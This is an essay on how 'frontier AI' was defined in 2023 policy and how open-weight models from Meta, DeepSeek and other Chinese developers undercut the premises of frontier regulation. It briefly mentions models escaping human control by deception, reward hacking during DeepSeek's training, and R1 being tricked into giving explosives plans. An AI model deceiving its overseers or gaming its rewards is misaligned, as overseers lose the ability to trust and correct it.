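# Open-weight and Chinese models and the idea of frontier AI

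## What "frontier AI" meant in 2023

"Frontier AI" is a policy term for the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments and companies adopted it in 2023, when they began writing rules and making promises about these models. Some used it for models that might be dangerous, and others for whichever models were best at the time. Nearly all of them had the same few companies in mind, most of them American. Most of these companies kept their models on their own servers, though Meta was already an exception. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have since published strong models that anyone can download. How much of the 2023 rulemaking still works depends on the assumptions behind it.

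### Models, weights and training

A large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the developer runs millions or billions of documents through the model, which predicts each next word. The predictions start as random guesses, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on carefully chosen data, either to improve it at a specialised task or to steer its behaviour. Post-training covers all training after the big initial run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which makes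 high-scoring outputs more likely.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to the UK government, developers in 2023 used the vast majority of it for pre-training, and developing a leading model cost tens of millions of pounds in total, with costs of hundreds of millions or even billions expected. Using a finished model costs far less because anyone who has the weights can run it without repeating the training, though this still tends to require advanced chips, usually rented from a cloud provider. Many more people can therefore afford to use or misuse a leading model than can afford to build one, and most of the 2023 debate about who may hold the weights stems from this difference in cost.

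The developer of a closed model keeps the weights or shares them only with hosts it has chosen. Customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API), and the developer can watch for abuse, block an account, change the model or switch it off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own or rented hardware, and train them further. "Open source" is an older and looser term, which Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* applies to models whose architecture, code, weights or data, in any combination, are public. The weights matter most here because whoever has them can skip the expensive initial training. The UK government noted that better prompts, better tools and new fine-tuning data all improve a model without much compute, so a wide range of people could do this work cheaply if they had easy access to a pre-trained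 model.

### Two definitions

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July, gave the term its best-known academic definition. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper used the term for very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put the public at severe risk. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented force, and escaping human control by deception.

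The important word in the definition is "could". The paper did not regard any model then in use as having capabilities of this kind, but it held that it was prudent to assume the next generation might. It argued that duties should apply before anyone knew whether it did.

That autumn, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, the paper that set the scope of the Bletchley meeting, defined frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The summit was held because of the dangers of AI, and concentrated on misuse and loss of control, but the definition compares models by capability and doesn't require them to be dangerous. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard were therefore already frontier AI in October 2023, whether or not they threatened public safety.

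The two definitions cover different models as time passes. Suppose a model can help an amateur make a weapon, and two years later five better models exist. The model has left the British category because it no longer matches the most advanced models, but it can remain in the category defined by danger because it can still help the amateur. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. Better defences, or the same help from another freely available source, could in principle take the model out of this category.

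Anderljung and colleagues knew that a regulator could not apply their definition directly, because nobody had a reliable way to tell before training whether a model would be dangerous. They suggested focusing instead on models that advance the state of the art, and initially identifying those by the amount of compute used in training, with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an illustration. Compute was thus a proxy for advancing the state of the art, which was itself a proxy for danger. Some of them preferred to define the frontier by novel and broad capabilities, and they conceded that none of the options they surveyed seemed fully satisfying. They also expected, rightly, that once some systems had shown dangerous capabilities, it would become possible to identify other training runs likely to produce the same capabilities without reaching the state of the art.

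Others soon combined the two meanings. Gradient Institute's *AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations* required a frontier model both to match the best models and to be possibly dangerous. The Bletchley Declaration, signed by the European Union and 28 countries including China, kept the British comparison. It also covered "specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, as quoted by Out-Law News, a legal news service. This addition fills a gap. Anderljung and colleagues cited a narrow drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules. They left such systems to more targeted rules, arguing that a developer who builds a specialised dangerous tool can foresee the harm.

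### The companies in view

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, all American companies (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight promises. The companies would test their models for biological, chemical, cyber and other risks by having insiders and outsiders attack them (red-teaming), share information about dangers with one another and governments, protect their weights, and reward people who reported flaws. They would also mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could do, support research on social harms, and use the technology on problems such as cancer and climate change.

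The promises about particular models covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text identifies as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. These promises therefore exempted every model already on the market and would apply only once a more powerful one was developed.

Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. Their joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (OpenAI, 2023), defines frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can do many kinds of task. Members had to develop and deploy such models and show a strong commitment to their safety. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), a report for Fortune, suggested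 that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum now describes itself as a non-profit that does not lobby.

These wordings differ in how they treat a company that comes second. Suppose a developer releases a model equal to the best one of six months earlier, and the leaders have since released better ones. Neither the July commitments nor the Forum's founding definition covers the model, because it does not exceed the current best. The British definition also includes models that match the current best, but this one does not. When a second group of companies signed up in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, so the commitments would still apply to a firm well behind the leaders when it improved on its own best model. The Frontier Model Forum later widened its membership definition to general-purpose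 models that outperform all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, which would probably include the second-placed developer's model. Under the definition based on danger, whether the model counts depends on what it could do, and the developer's rank makes no difference in itself.

Meta signed the White House commitments but was not among the Forum's founders. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that it had also chosen to release the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories were more reluctant and sometimes cited misuse as the reason. The commitments require companies to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights and to limit the risk of "unsanctioned release". This wording covers theft and leaks by employees, so a company that decides to publish its weights does not break the commitments. Ee and O'Brien considered the lack of guidance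 on such decisions one of the most notable omissions. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the July paper with 23 others, made a similar point in a comment for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023). He said that developers of models that could put national security at risk should probably face "guardrails" on distributing them widely.

People already knew about open weights in 2023, since one of the seven companies at the White House was publishing them. It seems that the companies could not agree about open release, and that the drafters wrote a text all seven could sign.

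### The reasoning as an argument

Put together from these documents, the case for frontier regulation has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier, in the most capable general-purpose models.
2. Only a few developers can reach the frontier.
3. These developers control their models after release.
4. The governments writing the rules can reach these developers.

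Therefore, governments can guard against the gravest risks from AI by placing duties on a few developers.

In 2023 each premise had some support. For the first, Anderljung and colleagues relied on scaling laws, the finding that a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute and data increase, and on the observation that models with more compute tend to have broader and deeper abilities. This is decent evidence about general ability but weaker evidence about any particular dangerous ability, since they also held that specific skills can emerge suddenly and unpredictably (other researchers call this an artefact of how people measure them). There was little direct evidence of danger. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* report a view that GPT-4 and comparable models made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated bad actors.

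Cost supported the second premise. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* expected "the few companies with access to the requisite resources" to build the leading models in the short term, with open-source models behind them but almost certainly improving. The third premise was true of a company that served its model through an API and kept it from being stolen, but it was already untrue of Meta. As for the fourth, the seven companies at the White House were American, and the July paper discussed mainly American regulation. The paper did raise the concern that strict rules might drive companies abroad. It proposed applying the rules to any model that people in a jurisdiction can use, because companies would not want to lose those customers.

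Even if dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier, they may not stay there, so the first premise alone gives a government only early warning. Protection also requires the premises about numbers and control, that few others can build the same thing and that those who have built it do not let it out. Because rules depend on different premises, the failure of one premise would badly damage some rules and leave others almost intact. The table below matches each main type of rule that Anderljung and colleagues discussed to the premise it most depends on.

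| Type of rule | Premise it most depends on | If the premise fails |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and outside testing before release | Dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier | Testers examine the wrong models |
| Registration and reporting by developers | Few developers can reach the frontier | The regulator has too many developers to follow, or misses some |
| Licence to develop | Few developers can reach the frontier | Licensing becomes a burden on a whole industry, or unlicensed developers build the same thing |
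| Licence to deploy | Developers control their models after release | Revoking the licence does not withdraw the model |
| Customer checks, limits on fine-tuning, monitoring, rollback | Developers control their models after release | Users run copies that the developer cannot see or change |
| Protection of weights against theft | Few developers can reach the frontier | The developer guards something that others can make or download |
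| Fines and loss of market access | Governments can reach the developers | The penalty falls on nobody, or only on domestic firms |
| Wider defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA | None of the four | The defences work as before |

Most of these rules depend on more than one premise. The binding ones all require that the developer be within reach of the law, and testing is more useful when the developer can still act on the results. Anderljung and colleagues hedged most on licensing, the most demanding rule. They reserved it for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and said that imposing it on 2023 systems could create excessive burdens.

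### Proliferation, open release and falling costs

The 2023 paper bases its case for regulation on three problems: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, it is hard to keep a deployed model from causing harm, and models can proliferate, giving their capabilities to criminals and hostile governments whom no regulator supervises. The paper lists three ways models can proliferate: open release, theft, and reproduction by another developer. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls non-proliferation "essential for safety, but difficult to achieve".

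The paper supported this with examples, which it did not claim were typical. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them; within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. DeepMind's Gopher, which outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests, apparently existed seven months after GPT-3 was announced, although DeepMind did not reveal it for another year. An open reproduction of DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 took about two years. In March 2023, a group at Stanford tried to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, which cost less than $600.

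The four cases bear on different premises. The LLaMA leak is evidence against the premise that developers can control a model after release. Gopher and the AlphaFold reproduction show that other well-equipped teams reached similar results independently, which is evidence against a leader staying alone for long, but hardly against such teams being few. The Stanford case looks the most alarming but is probably the weakest of the four because, according to the paper, later research suggested that the method does not match the larger model's capabilities. For models behind an API, the paper's estimate was that it usually took one to two years for somebody to reproduce or improve on a newly announced result.

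"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) called open release a potential public good because it lowers the cost of using advanced AI and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. The paper proposed more restraint for frontier models, though not a ban, just as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the company concerned has had time to fix it.

A sample protocol set out four levels of risk. If an assessment found a model extremely unlikely to pose severe risks, even after later enhancement, frontier regulation would add no restrictions and the developer could publish the weights. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer might withhold the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model for, say, 12 months. If no serious problems emerged, the model could then move to the lowest risk level. A model with some severe risks and some safe uses would require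 identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and close monitoring. If no safeguard could reliably contain a model's severe risks, the developer should keep it secure and undeployed, and consider deleting it.

Everything between the two extremes depends on the developer still controlling the model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to roll a model back at short notice if new risks emerged. One way they suggested to preserve that ability was "not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe". They also acknowledged that a developer may be unable to tighten access to a model that has already spread.

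As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. The UK government cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved compute requirements each year for vision and language models. At that rate, a capability that takes $100 million of compute today would take about $12.5 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the threshold might fall over time by a formula, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. They also noted that a developer could publish the weights of a model just below the threshold, and somebody else could then train it past the threshold. To address this, they tentatively suggested minimal requirements for publishing models one or two orders of magnitude below the regulator's threshold.

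They had no plan for the cost falling so far that the second premise no longer held. They listed this possibility among their uncertainties and conceded that their regime partly relied on highly capable models continuing to need large resources. If "millions of actors rather than a handful" could build frontier models, they wrote, the best approach might change significantly, with more effort going into regulating how people use the models and protecting against dangerous uses that nobody could stop any longer.

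## Llama and DeepSeek-R1 as counterexamples

Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek-R1 weaken different premises of the 2023 argument. Meta is an American company that had signed the White House commitments. DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025, is a Chinese start-up that had signed none of the 2023 commitments.

### LLaMA, the leak and the senators

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the family as a way for researchers without large computing budgets to study language models, and the licence allowed only research use. Willison's *Introducing LLaMA* quotes the paper's claim that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at about a tenth of the size, and could run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Meta had trained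 that version for longer, on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

The leak began when a member of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted the weights as a torrent. People who download a torrent also pass the file on to others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Vice called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model and reported that Meta did not deny it. Meta told reporters that it would keep its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023).

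Three months later, two American senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In their letter of 6 June (US Senate, 2023), they argued that Meta should have foreseen the leak, given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, what Meta had done to stop them spreading, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead.

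The harms in the letter are mostly spam, fraud, malware and harassment. In the senators' main example, ChatGPT refused to write a note asking for money in the name of someone's son, but LLaMA wrote it. That doesn't require a frontier model, so the letter is weak evidence that LLaMA was dangerous in the sense that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. The senators' better argument was that a developer can update a centralised model when people abuse it, whereas a model like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors". They also granted that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. Experts who spoke to VentureBeat nevertheless took the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

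On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters. This time Meta permitted commercial use as well as research.

### Llama 3.1 405B

LLaMA and Llama 2 were well behind GPT-4, so one could still say in 2023 that the models outside their developers' control were not frontier models. This became hard to maintain on 23 July 2024, when Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using almost 50 times as much compute as for the largest Llama 2. The paper compares it with the closed models of the day on 16 tests, including these five (scores in per cent):

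| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |

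Llama 3.1 405B beat that version of GPT-4 on 14 of the 16 tests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 8 of the 15 that have a Claude score. Several of its wins over Claude were by less than a point, and it trailed both newer models on the hardest knowledge and science questions. Meta's summary, that the model was "close to matching the state-of-the-art", seems fair for tests of this kind. The British definition covers models that match the most advanced ones, so Llama 3.1 405B either qualified or narrowly missed.

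Zuckerberg published an open letter on the same day to defend the release. He argued that Meta would lose little revenue by giving a model away, because its business did not rely on selling access to models, and that a widely used open standard would protect it from depending on a rival's closed platform. On safety, he argued that many people can inspect an open model, and that large institutions with more computing power could hold off small bad actors who had the same weights. He also thought that closing models would not keep them from China, because the weights fit on a portable drive and most technology companies could not stop a determined spy.

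The last point is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on closed weights, but it is at least as good a reason to improve security as to publish the weights. The argument about large institutions depends on the assumption that defence is mainly a matter of having more compute. That is plausible for spam filters but much less so for biological weapons, where the attacker needs to succeed only once. The commercial argument could hold only as long as Meta kept the same business plan.

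Llama contradicted the premise that developers control their models after release, first because the weights leaked and then because Meta chose to release them openly. The other premises held up fairly well. Few companies besides Meta could have paid for a training run of that size. The American government could also reach Meta easily: the senators wrote to a named executive in California, set a deadline of 15 June, and reminded him that Meta was under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission. But they could not get the weights back. They asked Meta about takedown notices and its efforts to track the model, but the answers could not remove copies people already had. The Llama models also gave no reason to doubt that dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier, since they followed closed models of similar ability.

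### Meta's change of course

In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion (*The Llama 4 Herd*, 2026). That July, Zuckerberg wrote in a public memo on superintelligence that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark (*Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, Axios) but did not release the new model's weights. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers for open models (*Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, Hindustan Times).

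Meta used to publish the weights of its flagship models and now decides model by model whether to do so. This lets it keep control of Muse Spark but not of any Llama model, since every downloaded copy still works. Meta chose to make this change, which no frontier rule required, and can reverse it.

### DeepSeek's base model

By then the best-known open-weight models came from China. Many Chinese laboratories had built their first models on the weights and architecture of Meta's Llama, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek began in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with long experience of running AI on large numbers of chips.

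In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture of experts: parts of its network consist of many parallel blocks ("experts"), and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, while Meta's largest Llama uses all 405 billion of its own, so V3 needs far less computation per token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes other efficiency measures, such as doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and keeping chips calculating while data moves between them. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

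But these were no longer the most advanced models. In September 2024 OpenAI had shown o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI did not publish its method.

### How reinforcement learning produced R1

DeepSeek did publish one. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later revised and published in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers began with V3-Base, the model as it stood after pre-training. They collected problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program can check. The first experiment, which produced the model R1-Zero, repeated the following cycle 10,400 times.

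1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. Each attempt contains some reasoning and then a final answer.
2. A program scores every attempt. In mathematics, an answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while code has to pass a set of tests. The program also rewards attempts that put the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.
3. The training procedure compares each score with the other scores for the same problem. An attempt's "advantage" is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

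$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

4. The procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how far a single update can go, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

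If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, the average score, ignoring the formatting reward, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the rare successes get the most weight in the update. If all 16 attempts are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

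Training teaches the model to reason without anyone showing it how. The model is more likely to reach a right answer when it checks its work, or drops a bad approach and tries another, so training makes such behaviour more common. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 16 attempts, the score was 86.7%.

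Two choices kept the process fairly stable and limited the computation it needed. An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict each attempt's score. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek also did not use another neural network to score answers to the reasoning problems, because a model under long training tends to find and exploit the scoring network's errors, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

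The result still depended heavily on the base model. V3-Base had seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pre-training, and DeepSeek concedes that the pre-training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the paper, pre-training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then selected the good ones. A weak base model would presumably have produced few good solutions to select.

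R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was poor at ordinary requests. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages:

- It took several thousand correct and readable solutions from R1-Zero, had human annotators and V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the results.
- It ran reinforcement learning again on checkable problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
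- It used the resulting model to generate many new solutions, kept the correct ones, and added examples of writing, translation and factual questions. It then fine-tuned on the whole set of about 800,000 examples.
- It ran a last round of reinforcement learning on both kinds of task. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, neural networks trained on judgements of helpfulness and safety supplied the score. DeepSeek used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking.

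The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek established reasoning skills with strict, rule-based rewards before adding looser ones because those skills are fragile early on.

R1 gained nearly all of its mathematical ability from the simple cycle of attempts and automatic checks, and the later stages mostly made the model usable. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only about two points above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model answers everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

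### Scores, licence and safeguards

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Its paper gives these scores for V3, R1 and the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, %) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
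| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults, %) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing, %) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, %) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was about equal to o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, somewhat weaker in science, and clearly weaker in code editing and factual knowledge. It improved most over V3 on tasks where a program can check the answer, as one would expect from its training method. It improved much less on software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning because the tests take too long to run. DeepSeek found it hard to use o1 from mainland China and copied the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports, so the comparison is not quite like for like, and differences of a point or less mean very little.

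R1's licence was as important as its scores. V3's terms had restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, but R1 came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the work. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, some of which run on a good laptop. It made them by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's 800,000 examples.

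DeepSeek's paper on R1 acknowledges that users can trick the model into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It also says that further fine-tuning could remove the protections. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and as superior when combined with an external "risk control system". That system is part of the service, so people who download the weights can run R1 without one.

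### What the $5.6 million paid for

The $5.576 million figure that made R1 famous is the cost of training V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million GPU hours it used on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounted for $5.328 million of the total and took a little under two months on 2,048 chips. The revised R1 paper reports another 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000, for turning V3-Base into R1, with about two-thirds of that spent on R1-Zero.

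Both figures cover only the final training runs. The V3 report excludes earlier research and trial runs of architectures, algorithms and data. Dean Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, lists the purchase of the chips, the data centre and the staff as further omissions. The V3 budget probably also leaves out a smaller cost, that of training an early R1-series model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. It lists only 5,000 GPU hours for post-training, far too few to have trained such a model if it needed anything like R1's 147,000. Many reports compared the $5.6 million, which is the rent for one run, with estimates of what American companies had spent on developing their models, which are closer to the cost of a whole project.

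The figure is credible for what it measures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The paper concludes that DeepSeek's architecture follows the known scaling laws.

### The market reaction, and whether R1 was a surprise

Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded on Apple's App Store, and the company was charging about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for o1. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which Meinhardt and colleagues describe as the biggest single-day loss by any company in US stock market history. Investors seem to have reasoned that if good models were this cheap, developers would need fewer chips.

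People who called R1 a shock had generally expected that OpenAI's reasoning method would stay out of reach for years and that American export controls, in force since October 2022, would keep Chinese developers far behind. Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, thought the first expectation was wrong from the start, because the basic idea behind o1 was simple and a government can't restrict a discovery the way it can restrict chips. He also pointed out that a flaw in the first version of the controls let Nvidia legally sell China the H800, which came close to the chips in American data centres, until the government tightened the rules in 2023. R1 was therefore a poor test of whether the controls worked. DeepSeek had also published well-regarded models and papers for at least a year, so specialists had some warning.

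The evidence favours the view that R1's cost and method were on trend. V3 took about as much computation as scaling laws predict, and R1's training applied a fairly simple recipe to V3. But scaling laws don't predict which company will reach a given capability next. By Ball's account, DeepSeek publicly matched o1 before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did. This was the part people had reason to find surprising, and it mattered most for frontier rules because they depended on knowing who the developers would be.

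R1 weakened the premise about legal reach far more than Llama had, because DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and American senators could not expect a prompt answer from it. As with Llama, the developer could not control the model after release, and R1's licence was more permissive.

The headlines overstated how much DeepSeek-R1 weakened the premise that few developers can reach the frontier. It added one company, with 2,048 advanced chips and a hedge fund behind it, to a short list. The published weights and training recipe probably matter more. Going by DeepSeek's budget, someone who downloads V3-Base and follows the paper could train a reasoning model for a few hundred thousand dollars in chip rental, about a twentieth of what V3 cost. Anderljung and colleagues had worried about a similar route in 2023.

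R1 gave no reason to doubt that dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier, because OpenAI had shown o1 four months earlier and had already announced its successor, o3. Ball also judged that neither o1 nor R1 was capable enough for truly dangerous uses, such as large autonomous cyberattacks, so in January 2025 the premise had hardly been tested.

### The other Chinese developers

In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations, including DeepSeek, that were developing powerful models and releasing them openly. The others included Alibaba (Qwen), the start-ups Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and a non-profit research institute in Beijing. The list also included Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.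 Licences also became less restrictive. Alibaba had limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research in 2024, but it released Qwen3 in 2025 under a licence that allows nearly any use.

The Stanford brief ranks open models by their results on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. On 4 December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The original R1, less than a year old, was near the bottom of this group. It was rated 69 points below the leader, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, which means users would prefer GLM's answer to R1's about 60% of the time.

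Such rankings depend a lot on the measure used. The same table lists scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and only three of the 22 Chinese models beat gpt-oss-120b on it. Users' votes partly reward style, and Meinhardt and colleagues themselves warn that developers can game the Arena. China's lead in open models at the end of 2025 was therefore clearer in the number and variety of its models than in their ability.

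Adoption figures support the same conclusion. Most developers share open models through Hugging Face, an American website. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of its downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Chinese laboratories were building on Llama in 2023, but in September 2025 Qwen overtook it as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63% of new derivative models on the site, which are made by modifying released weights, were based on Chinese models.

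None of these figures measures use directly. One person may download a model many times, and when a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the figures don't record that use. The number of derivatives probably matters most for regulation, because the original model's developer did not make them and may know nothing about them.

A regulator could still list a dozen or two capable developers, so the premise that there are few of them is weaker but still holds. The number is far below the "millions of actors" that Anderljung and colleagues said would call for a different approach. But it includes only organisations that can train a strong model from scratch, and far more can modify one.

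### Kimi K3

In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*). They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the ranking covers only buyers who shop around, many of whom care about price. Xiaomi is best known for its phones, so its place on the list suggests that the ability to train such models had spread widely. In September it released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which by Xiaomi's account led the open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index with 46.3 points, ahead of GLM-5.3 with 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 44 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*).

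Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in Moonshot's own tests K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but trailed Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot promised to publish the full weights by 27 July, and by September Xiaomi was treating K3 as one of the leading open-weight models in its comparison.

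The reaction in America was sharper than it had been to R1. In 2025 Ball had written that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks until truly dangerous capabilities appeared, though he said the balance might change as models improved. By July 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, and he warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

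Moonshot had a practical reason to release its weights. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that open weights let a company like Moonshot use hardware that other hosts have already paid for, while still selling subscriptions and API access. He thought limited access to chips made this strategy more attractive but did not fully explain it. If he is right, export controls meant to hold Chinese developers back have also given them a reason to release the weights of their best models.

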